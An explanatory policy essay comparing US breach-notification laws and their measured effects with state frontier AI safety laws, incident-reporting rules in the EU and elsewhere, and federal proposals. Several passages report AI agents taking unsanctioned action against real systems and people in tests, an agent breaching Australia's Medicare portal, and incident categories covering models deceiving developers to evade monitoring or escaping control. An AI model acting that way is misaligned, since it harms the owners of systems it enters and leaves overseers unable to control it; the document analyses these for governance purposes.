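California passed its breach-notification law in 2002, and it took effect in July 2003. A business that holds unencrypted personal data on Californians must tell them promptly if an unauthorised person obtains the data. Luck played a large part in the law's passage. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) quotes Joe Simitian, the legislator who co-wrote the law, attributing its passage to a spelling error, a page-three news story and the quirks of a departing senator, among other things.

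Early in 2005 it became public that criminals posing as legitimate customers had obtained records on more than 100,000 people from ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal data. ChoicePoint at first wrote only to the Californians among them. It admitted that without California's law it would not have told any of the victims, according to eWeek's *Congress Still AWOL on Data Breach Disclosures*. Legislators elsewhere could see that their own residents would have heard nothing, and they moved fast:

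| Year | States whose first law took effect | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 1 (California) | 1 |
| 2005 | 8 | 9 |
| 2006 | 19 | 28 |
| 2007 | 8 | 36 |
| 2008 | 6 | 42 |
| 2009 | 3 | 45 |

The last two states, South Dakota and Alabama, followed in 2018. Most states acted without knowing whether such laws reduced identity theft, because the first statistical estimate appeared only in 2008. As with exhaust controls, the early evidence showed that companies could comply. To explain this kind of rush, Romanosky and colleagues cite the political scientist Jack Walker, who argued in 1969 that legislators hesitate to go first, but once enough states have a law, it looks like something every state ought to have, and even weak demands for it become hard to resist.

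### Fifty versions of one duty

The duty follows the customer's home, not the company's. A shop in Oregon that loses data on Californians has to obey California's law for those customers, so a national retailer may have to follow dozens of laws after one breach. The main differences are these:

| | Some states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Someone accessed or acquired the data | Misuse or harm is likely |
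| Recipients | The people affected | Also the attorney general or the credit agencies |
| Deadline | "Without unreasonable delay" | A fixed limit, often 45, 60 or 90 days |
| Stolen encrypted data | Exempt | Not exempt if the thief also has the key |
| Lawsuits by customers | No | Yes |

Suppose a retailer loses a laptop with customer records from California and Oregon, and concludes after an investigation that nobody is likely to misuse them. It must still notify the Californians. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) lists Oregon among the states with an exception for harmless breaches, so the Oregonians may not be told.

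Even the letters differ. California has required a set format since 2016, with headings for what happened and what to do about it. Massachusetts forbids companies to tell customers how the breach occurred or how many people it affected, as Kesari (2024) explains in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*

### Why the federal bills failed

The ChoicePoint case led to congressional hearings and several bills, but two successive Congresses, one under each party, passed none of them. After the retailer Target and others lost customer data in 2013, senators revived the old bills. Insurance Journal's *State Laws Complicate Data Breach Notification Policy* (2014) reported that the question of whether a federal law would override the state laws was still an obstacle.

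A House committee approved a breach-notification bill in 2015 with no Democratic votes. The bill's Democratic cosponsor voted against it because of how it treated health information, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *Data Breach Notification Legislation on the Agenda for 114th Congress*. Other Democrats feared that it would weaken protection in states with stronger laws. A 2018 draft would also have weakened protection in those states, by overriding their laws and making companies liable only if a breach was reasonably likely to lead to identity theft, fraud or economic loss (*House Draft Data Security Bill Preempts Stronger State Safeguards* (2018)).

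By then the deadlock was hard to break. Companies wanted a federal law mainly so that they could follow one rule instead of fifty, and a federal minimum that let states add more would not have given them that. Overriding state laws would have taken rights away from people who already had them. A law that copied only the provisions the state laws shared would have added nothing, since every state had them by 2018.

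Carmakers had also faced differing state rules, but complying with them was far more expensive. A second version of an engine costs millions, while revising a breach letter takes only a lawyer's time, and a company can avoid even that by sending everyone the letter that the strictest state requires. Companies covered by breach-notification laws therefore had less reason than carmakers to accept a tough federal law in exchange for uniform rules.

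Congress has acted only in particular sectors. Health-care organisations have federal notification duties, and a 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to the government within 72 hours. General privacy law has followed a similar course. California passed the first broad consumer privacy law in 2018, and nearly half the states now have one (Solove, 2026, *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*). In April 2026 House Republicans released a draft federal law that would override the state laws, deepening the partisan divide (Kerry, 2026, *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*). By September, experts thought a federal privacy law was highly unlikely to pass that year (Quinlan, 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*).

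### What a state without the law adds

Identity theft rose in most states in the mid-2000s, so a simple before-and-after comparison would make almost any breach law look harmful. A state that has not yet passed the law shows how much of the rise would have happened anyway. In this invented example, State A adopts a law and State B does not:

| | Reports per 100,000 people, before | After | Change |
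|---|---|---|---|
| State A (law) | 100 | 114 | +14% |
| State B (no law) | 50 | 60 | +20% |

If State A had followed State B's trend, it would have had 120 reports. It had 114, so the estimated effect of the law is a 5 percent fall, even though identity theft went up. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. State B's lower starting level doesn't matter, because the method compares only changes.

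The method assumes that, without the law, both states would have followed the same trend. Suppose that a gang active only in State B caused three of its 60 reports. Without the gang, State B's rate would have risen by 14 percent, as State A's did, which would mean the law had no effect. With only two states, researchers could not tell whether the law or the gang caused the difference. With 45 states adopting laws at different times, one gang affects the result much less, which is why staggered adoption is so useful to researchers.

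### The first estimate: about 6 percent

Romanosky and colleagues used complaints of identity theft that victims had sent to the FTC. The agency publishes yearly totals, so the researchers requested monthly figures under the Freedom of Information Act and grouped them into half-years from 2002 to 2009. Fifty states over 16 half-years gave them 800 observations. Their main equation was, in simplified form:

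$$\ln(\text{reports}_{s,t}) = \beta \times \text{law}_{s,t} + \text{state}_s + \text{period}_t + \text{controls}_{s,t} + \text{error}_{s,t}$$

Here *law* is 1 if state *s* had a breach law in period *t*, and 0 otherwise. The state term absorbs lasting differences between states, such as Arizona's high rate, and the period term absorbs national changes over time. The controls include income, unemployment, population, other credit laws and reports of other kinds of fraud. The estimate of β, the effect of the law, was −0.057, a fall of about 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 1.7 to 9.8 percent. In the version published in 2011, Romanosky and colleagues put the fall at 6.1 percent.

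States with severe identity theft might have passed laws sooner, which would have distorted the comparison. The researchers checked and found no link between a state's identity-theft rate and how early or how quickly it acted. Accidents of state politics also affected the timing, which helped the comparison. Some states took under three months from filing a bill to putting it into force, and one took about 30 months.

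The estimate is still fragile. According to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, an early draft covering 2002 to 2007 found an average fall of only 2 percent, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. A trade magazine reported this as proof that the laws did not work, but the blog post *Please read more carefully* objected that the data might have been too poor to show an effect. In the later manuscript, the fall shrinks to about 4 percent and becomes only marginally significant when the researchers use the rate per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm of the count.

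The size of the effect is also a little surprising. The FTC's figures cover all identity theft, including stolen wallets, and according to the published article, breaches caused at most 35 percent of the cases with a known cause. For all identity theft to fall by 6.1 percent, theft resulting from breaches would have had to fall by at least 17 percent (6.1 divided by 35). Yet fewer than one in ten of the people ChoicePoint notified accepted its offer of free credit monitoring. Companies may have improved their security enough to explain the rest of the drop, but the study did not measure this.

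### Later studies disagree

Vaaler and Greenwood extended the period to 2019 and also counted breaches, using the archive of the non-profit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. They found no significant fall in the number of breaches or stolen records. Identity theft fell in the years up to 2010, but not over the whole period.

Their count of breaches has a weakness that Romanosky and colleagues had pointed out years earlier. A breach law makes more breaches public, so the count can hide a fall in breaches. If breaches fell from 100 to 80 while the share that became known rose from 50 to 62.5 percent, the archive would show 50 both times. The study may also have dated some laws too late. Its table gives 2014 for Florida's law, while Romanosky and colleagues give 2005, and the dates for Texas, Connecticut and Vermont differ by four to six years. The later Florida date is probably there because the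 state replaced its first law in 2014. If the estimates use these dates, they count Florida as having no law for nine years when it had one, and errors of this kind push an estimate towards zero.

Kesari asked which parts of the laws work. For each state that adopted a provision, he built a weighted mix of states without it whose identity-theft rates had moved in step with that state's, then compared the two after adoption. The average differences, over two decades of data, were:

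| Provision | Change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify customers | −5.6% |
| Notice to the attorney general or another regulator | −9.6% |
| Fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| Encrypted data covered if the key is stolen too | −11.5% |
| Customers may sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

The last row is odd, since requiring more disclosure should not cause more theft. Kesari suggests that companies investigate breaches carefully to qualify for the exemption, and improve their security in the process. That is plausible but unproven. An earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff, which he discusses, used a different method and a shorter period and reached opposite conclusions about low-risk exemptions, encryption and deadlines. Both studies found that notifying regulators reduces identity theft, so that is the safest finding in the table.

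Others have looked at whether disclosure hurts companies, since fear of losing customers is supposed to make them careful. In 2014 Home Depot, a chain of home-improvement shops, disclosed the theft of 56 million card numbers. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) compared 188 Home Depot shops that had a branch of the chain's main rival within three miles with 114 that did not. Sales did not fall more at the shops near the rival. The sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a drop of around 16 percent, but the estimate for customer visits rules out a drop of more than about 5 percent.

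Other evidence suggests that companies do respond to the laws. Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, found significantly fewer breaches at companies after the laws began. Ashraf and Sunder (2023), in *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, found that companies' cost of raising money from shareholders fell after the laws passed, which they interpret as a sign that managers had reduced the risk of attacks. After two decades and fifty laws, researchers still dispute the basic effect, though the laws have probably done a little good.

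### States as laboratories

The hope that states will learn from one another goes back to a 1932 Supreme Court case, in which the court struck down an Oklahoma law requiring a licence to make and sell ice. In his dissent, Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try "novel social and economic experiments without risk to ...". Other states could then copy the experiments that worked.

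The economist Susan Rose-Ackerman argued in 1980 that this arrangement gives states a reason not to experiment. Suppose that a new policy costs $5 million to try, has an even chance of working, and if it works is worth $15 million to each state that adopts it. A state that goes first gains $2.5 million on average. A state that waits for another to try it gains $7.5 million on average, because it avoids the cost of the trial and copies the policy only if it works. Every state would rather wait, although the country would gain hundreds of millions on average from a single trial. Politicians are also cautious because a failed experiment can lose them an election, while people in the other states that learn from it cannot vote for them.

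Steven Callander and Bård Harstad found a different problem in a 2015 paper, *Experimentation in Federal Systems*. In their model, states choose both whether to experiment and which policy to try. If a state tries a policy its neighbours would also like, they can learn from its trial instead of running their own. If it tries one that suits only itself, they have to run their own trials. States therefore choose policies too different to teach one another much, although the country would learn most if they chose similar ones. Callander and Harstad's remedy is to let states experiment and then have the central government impose a single policy on all of them. The chance to set the national rule would give states a reason to try policies that others could accept.

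Breach laws fit neither model well. California went first, but weighing costs and benefits had little to do with it. Simitian has said that, as a new legislator, he wanted a bill that was likely to pass. Politicians can win credit for a new law long before anyone knows whether it works, so they have less reason to wait. The other states copied the core of California's law and varied the details, which kept their policies similar enough to compare and is close to what Callander and Harstad think best for learning. Congress never passed the national rule that was supposed to follow.

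State governments are short of money and staff, and they have the incentive to wait that Rose-Ackerman described. Tyler and Gerken (2021) argue in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy* that coordinated networks of outside organisations, such as interest groups, make state experiments possible. The technology industry's influence on this year's chatbot bills fits their account. Who wrote a law may not matter to a researcher, as long as the law takes effect in some states and not in others. But an organisation that wanted the law from the start has little reason to drop it if the results are poor.

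Some evidence suggests that states do copy what works. In a 2006 paper, the political scientist Craig Volden studied the Children's Health Insurance Program, in which states use federal money to insure children in poorer families and design the cover themselves. He reported that states were more likely to copy the programmes of states that had reduced the share of poor children without insurance. They also copied states that resembled them. Success was easy to see because every state was trying to lower the same number. States that passed breach laws had no such number, although the FTC was collecting complaints that researchers later used to calculate one.

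### Drones: data without a plan

The federal government has sometimes set up experiments on purpose. In 2012 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to create test sites where companies and researchers could fly drones, so that the agency could learn how drones could safely share airspace with other aircraft. The FAA chose six sites in 2013, including Alaska, Nevada and North Dakota, and later added a seventh in New Mexico.

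By January 2020 the sites had hosted thousands of research flights. In a report that month, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the FAA had no plan for analysing the data the sites sent in. The agency also shared little of the research with the public, partly out of concern for companies' confidential information. The GAO recommended that the FAA develop an analysis plan and share more of the research.

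A second programme involved local governments. In October 2017 the president ordered a three-year pilot in which state, local and tribal governments would work with companies on drone uses that ordinary rules restricted, such as flights beyond the operator's sight. The Department of Transportation selected ten participants in 2018. The pilot led to practical results, including the first federal certificate for a drone delivery company, Wing, which was working with the participant in Virginia. But the participants mostly tested different uses in different places. One delivered medical samples, for example, while another inspected infrastructure. Such trials can show that a use is possible, but they are much less useful for finding out which of two rules is safer, because that requires similar flights under different rules.

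Researchers have learned more about the effects of a rule from the breach laws than from the drone programmes, although nobody designed the laws as an experiment. The FTC collected the same kinds of complaints from every state, starting before almost all the laws existed, and gave the figures to outsiders who asked. The drone programmes had a purpose, official sites and many flights, but the agency running them had not decided in advance how it would use the results.

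### One model in fifty states

Breach laws could have different effects in different states because a company can notify Californians and not Oregonians, as ChoicePoint did. If one state required a frontier developer to make a change, the developer, like the chatbot companies, would probably make it everywhere at once, leaving no unaffected state for comparison. Kesari suspects that something similar happened with later breach laws, because companies that had already adopted the strictest states' standards nationwide had nothing left to change when other states caught up.

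Thierer (2025), of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee that states cannot act as laboratories when one or two large ones in effect set the rules for the whole country. He urged Congress to override state rules on frontier models, also citing compliance costs and the states' lack of access to classified information. But if the aim is to learn, his argument about laboratories does not favour a federal law, which would leave no differences between states at all.

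Small numbers are a further obstacle. Victims sent the FTC roughly 240,000 reports of identity theft a year, yet researchers still argue about whether a 6 percent fall was real. If a state received ten reports of serious frontier incidents a year, a 6 percent fall would be less than one report.

Researchers could still compare developers just above a legal threshold with those just below it, or the same developer's conduct before and after a duty begins. With perhaps a dozen companies, though, either comparison could detect only a large effect. State offices will differ more than the models do. Two states may receive reports of the same incident, and if one files its copy while the other sends the developer questions, an outsider could compare what each state learned. That may be the comparison most worth making, since notifying regulators is the provision on which the breach studies agree.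 It would require the states to record what they did with each report, and someone with time to read the records.

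## State frontier AI laws: what they borrowed and what their first year shows

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers since September 2025, and the three laws are much more alike than the breach-notification laws were. Only California's was in force during 2026. Incident reports filed under it are confidential, and the state does not have to summarise them until January 2027. So far the laws provide much evidence about how states copy rules but very little about how developers behave under them.

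### One law in three versions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers, whose revenue including affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework. The framework explains how the company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally.

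The law requires each company to write and follow its own framework instead of meeting a standard set by the state. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

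New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls the result a "Sacramento Effect", after California's capital, because the amendments brought New York's law into line with California's by March 2026. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the remaining differences minor but meaningful.

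Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Its definitions are almost identical to California's. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the three laws look intentionally coordinated, and CSIS reports that key state legislators did work together.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
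| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
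| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

These penalties are small for the companies concerned. A developer with revenue of $500 million could be fined at most 0.2 percent of that for one violation in California, while a carmaker that misreports a series of crashes risks about $139 million. The penalty sections in California and Illinois also cover only large frontier developers, so a smaller one must report a critical safety incident but faces no fine under those sections if it doesn't.

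Numerical thresholds are harder to escape than New York City's hiring law, which leaves employers to decide whether it covers them, but outsiders cannot easily check the computing threshold. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI, which estimates how much computing developers use, tracked only three models above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, according to CSIS. Developers seldom publish their computing totals, so the true number of models may be higher.

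The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement every year from January 2027. The state will publish a list of those that have filed, so people can ask about any developer missing from it. New York will also require statements, renewed every two years, and will charge large developers for the cost of the office that oversees them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois charges a similar fee, but California does not. A fee may matter more than any wording in the statute because it pays for the staff who check compliance.

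### Four kinds of critical safety incident

All three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
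4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth kind of incident can be reportable before anyone has suffered harm. The theft of a frontier model's weights is probably the clearest case for an early warning, but it becomes reportable only when somebody gets hurt. In the part of SB 53 on whistleblowers, California's legislators used a wider definition that also covers thefts that damage property. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but the legislators kept the narrower one for incident reports.

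The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident. Illinois's 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. If engineers found strong signs of an incident on 1 March and confirmed it on 15 March, the Illinois report would be due by 4 March. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when it confirmed it, and report on 30 March.

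### What the vetoed bill had

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone much further. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and companies that rent out computing clusters to check who their customers were. It also included developer liability rules, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace counts among the bill's most controversial provisions. CSIS found the shutdown requirement in none of the newer state bills it compared.

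Governor Gavin Newsom gave a different reason for his veto. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 53 does not address that objection, since it keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. An earlier draft would have had the attorney general propose ways to manage the risk from smaller developers, but the legislature also dropped that provision. SB 53 changed the burdens on developers far more than the range of models covered, which suggests that the industry's opposition influenced the law more than the governor's stated reason did.

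SB 1047 would have set a 72-hour reporting deadline. SB 53 lengthened it to 15 days, and New York and Illinois went back to 72 hours.

Requirements for outside checks were the most contested. In July 2025, legislators amended SB 53 to require the use of outside evaluators, but they removed the requirement before the final vote. New York's bill at first required large developers to hire auditors, but that requirement was also dropped after what CSIS describes as fierce opposition.

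Illinois kept the independent audit requirement. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two laws. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can require it to read them on the premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state.

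These rules avoid some of the trouble that New York City had with its hiring audits. Auditors must describe their methods and conflicts of interest, and the state will have copies of the reports. But the audit covers only compliance with the section on frameworks and publications. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so an auditor need not check whether the developer failed to report one, unless the developer made a commitment about incident reporting in its framework. Audits of different companies will also be hard to compare, because each measures a company against a document that the company wrote.

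### From aviation, cars and medicine to the statute

After his veto, Newsom commissioned the California report by Bommasani and colleagues, which drew on the reporting of accidents and faults in aviation, cars and medicine. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, SB 53 sought to implement the report's recommendations. Some of the law's opening findings repeat the report's principles almost word for word. One principle named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key ways to increase transparency, but the corresponding sentence of the statute omits third-party evaluations.

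The reporting duty shows a similar selection:

| Feature | Older system that has it | In SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Makers must report, and the public may | Medical devices | Yes |
| A shorter deadline for urgent danger | Medical devices | Yes |
| A harmless fault counts if a repeat could kill or seriously injure | Medical devices | No, apart from deception of the developer |
| The deadline runs from any allegation, even an unverified one | Cars | No |
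| Outsiders can read individual reports | Cars and medical devices | No |
| A permanent body investigates | Aviation | No |

SB 53 borrows the outline of older reporting systems but omits most of what makes them informative. Its form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the model was in internal use. The statute does not require the model's version, the number of people using it, or the cause. The Office of Emergency Services could presumably add these questions, since the law lists what the form must include without limiting it to those entries. Adding them would avoid some of the gaps that researchers found in medical-device reports.

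### Old channels and old triggers

Some other governments have instead sent AI incidents through reporting systems they already ran. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 countries and the EU, none of which was home to a frontier developer by the study's definition. It found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, eight of which used channels built for financial crime, cyber incidents, breaches of personal or health data, or online safety.

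They conclude that a reporting channel borrowed for AI incidents still covers only the kinds of events it was built for. If an AI failure exposes no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment, there may be no duty to report it, however bad the consequences. Their clearest example is South Korea, whose binding AI law covers general-purpose models but has no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies, so a bank should tell its supervisor about an AI failure, but a hospital has no channel for reporting the same failure.

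Governments that borrow an existing reporting channel can change what triggers a report. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells financial bodies to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises suspicion, so officials can identify the AI cases later. Borrowing also helps because the regulator already has powers over the firms and everyone knows how to report. Mature financial rules require firms to group related incidents and look for a common cause, which none of the AI-specific rules in the study does.

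The American states did the reverse, creating a new trigger for reporting but sending the reports to existing offices. In California and Illinois the reports go to officials who prepare for earthquakes and floods, and in New York to the regulator of banks and insurers. Emergency officials are a sensible choice for a disaster already under way, but they are less likely to know what to do with a report that a model has been deceiving its developer. New York's regulator can at least write further rules and ask for additional reports.

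Working arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses are still rare. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries as of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable ones.

### A year of confidential reports

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. Reports of critical safety incidents, summaries of internal risk assessments, and whistleblower reports are exempt from the state's open-records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. The attorney general must do the same for the whistleblower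 reports. Illinois will not produce its first summary until January 2029.

The legislature justified this secrecy by arguing that publishing a report could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to keep a report confidential for the first few weeks, but a weaker one a year later, when the developer may have withdrawn the model.

Outsiders can still compare a company's published framework with its published model reports and complain if the two don't match, but only the attorney general can sue. They can also test the trigger against incidents that became public by other means. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute alone recorded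 19 such events in ten test runs.

SB 53 would probably not have required a report of any of the institute's 19 events. The first three kinds of incident do not fit unless somebody was injured or a catastrophe followed. The fourth covers deception of the model's developer, and an agent that acts against a stranger's system may never deceive its developer. The number of events would not change this. Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared SB 53 with the EU's AI Act and found that neither has a way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report. If California's first summary contains no incidents, that will be very weak evidence that developers had a safe year.

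### Two European channels

The EU has separate reporting forms for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, under Article 73 of the AI Act, and for the most capable general-purpose models, under Article 55. The Act gives few details about reporting for general-purpose models, so a voluntary Code of Practice sets the deadlines for companies that sign it. Sidhu and colleagues list the deadlines for high-risk systems, and CSIS lists those in the Code.

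| What happened | High-risk system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

Both European triggers are much lower than the American ones. Harm to one person is enough, even if the AI led to it only indirectly. A suicide that a chatbot contributed to could therefore be reportable in Europe, though not under SB 53.

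Two reporting channels can each produce a partial account of the same failure. If a fault in a general-purpose model caused a hiring tool to break the law, the tool's maker might report to a national authority and the model's maker to the EU's AI Office, each describing only what it could see. In the 20 jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found no body responsible for combining such reports. A recent amendment to the Act lets some providers report directly to the AI Office, which may reduce the problem.

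The AI Office can also learn of near misses, but only through the developer's judgement. The Code defines a near miss and leaves the company to assess whether it undermines the model's safety case. If the company thinks it does, the AI Office will usually learn of it from a revised safety document before an incident report.

### The Medicare portal: who would have had to report?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

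The deadlines below assume that OpenAI discovered the breach on 30 June. If it found out later, they would move accordingly.

| Regime | Report required? | From whom and to whom | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on car crashes, medical devices, hiring software and chatbots | No | Nobody | None |
| American breach-notification laws | Only if the portal held data on a state's residents | The holder of the data, to the people affected | Varies by state |
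| California's SB 53 | Probably not | OpenAI, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 July |
| RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Probably not, and neither was in force | OpenAI, to the state | 3 July |
| EU Code of Practice | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | OpenAI, to the AI Office | 5 July |
| Australian guidance | No binding duty | Nobody | None |

Whether California required a report depends on the four kinds of incident its law covers. The agent did not steal a model's weights, and its effects were minor, far below the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI may well have lost control of the agent, but that counts only if somebody died or was injured. A report would also have been due if the agent had deceived OpenAI to evade its controls and this showed materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI itself would have made that judgement.

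Europe's Code comes closest, with a category for serious cybersecurity breaches and a five-day deadline. It is much less certain that the Code applies to a breach in Australia, or that a breach with minor effects is serious enough. Australia's own guidance covers model developers, but Schwab and colleagues classify it as soft law, and it does not specify what event should trigger a report.

Even a report to every office in the table might not have reached Canberra. California's officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but foreign governments are not on the list. A European report would have gone to Brussels. Breach-notification laws are meant to inform the people affected, but they put the duty on whoever holds the data. Here the Australian side held the data, and if the breach happened by 30 June, it did not find out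 for at least nine weeks. A duty on developers to tell the owner of any system their agent enters without permission would fill this gap, but none of the three state laws contains one.

### Washington: an order, a draft and three bills

Congress has twice failed to override state AI laws, including when it dropped a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill in 2025. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with laws the administration considers onerous. The White House followed in March 2026 with an outline for a single national standard. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026) reports that the administration defended the outline by citing "woke" state laws and gave Colorado's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act as examples.

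After Anthropic released Mythos in April, the White House briefly considered requiring government review of the most capable models before release, according to CSIS. The order that Trump signed on 1 June made the review voluntary. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law the next day (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In the same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act.

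Their draft borrowed heavily from state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's rules for frontier models closely track the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Institute for Law & AI describes one section on transparency and incident reporting, similar to SB 53, and another on outside audits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models, would have administered both sections with $100 million a year. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

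Congress had also borrowed California's limits on car exhaust, but by then it knew that manufacturers could meet them. When Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, they could copy the text of SB 53 but had no results from it, because the law had been in force for five months and nobody outside the state government could read any incident reports.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three other proposals that were before Congress early that month. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

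- **The FRONTIER Act**, a revised bill from Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

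The SAFE AI Act would bring back developer liability, which SB 1047 included but the 2025 state bills did not. Of the proposals, liability for unintended actions against third parties comes closest to covering the Medicare breach, because it would not require deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

A federal law could replace some state duties even if it didn't override state law. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of the state's incident-reporting rule. Illinois has a similar clause, but only for federal rules that also require independent audits. If Congress passed a reporting requirement without audits, a developer might be able to stop reporting to California but would still have to report to Illinois.

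## Arguments for and against building frontier rules on narrow evidence

Researchers who disagree about the dangers of AI also disagree about whether records of its use in cars, clinics and hiring are a sound basis for frontier rules. Those who expect most harm to come from particular uses of AI find these records valuable, while those who worry about rare catastrophes think a government relying on them will act too late.

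### Harm at the point of use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that regulators are right to concentrate on how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. They make an exception for measures such as transparency requirements. If they are right, the most important records are those that sector regulators already collect.

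One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an employee a misleading email to steal a password. The criminal can ask a model to write a persuasive message, but so can a marketing department, and the model cannot tell the two requests apart. Filters that scan incoming mail and browsers that block malicious sites work regardless of who wrote the message. An email provider's log of blocked attacks may therefore be more useful to a government than a test of the model. For biological weapons, they likewise want the main checks to be on purchases of dangerous materials and equipment.

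They also expect organisations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. If so, small failures would come before large ones, and a record of the small ones would serve as a warning.

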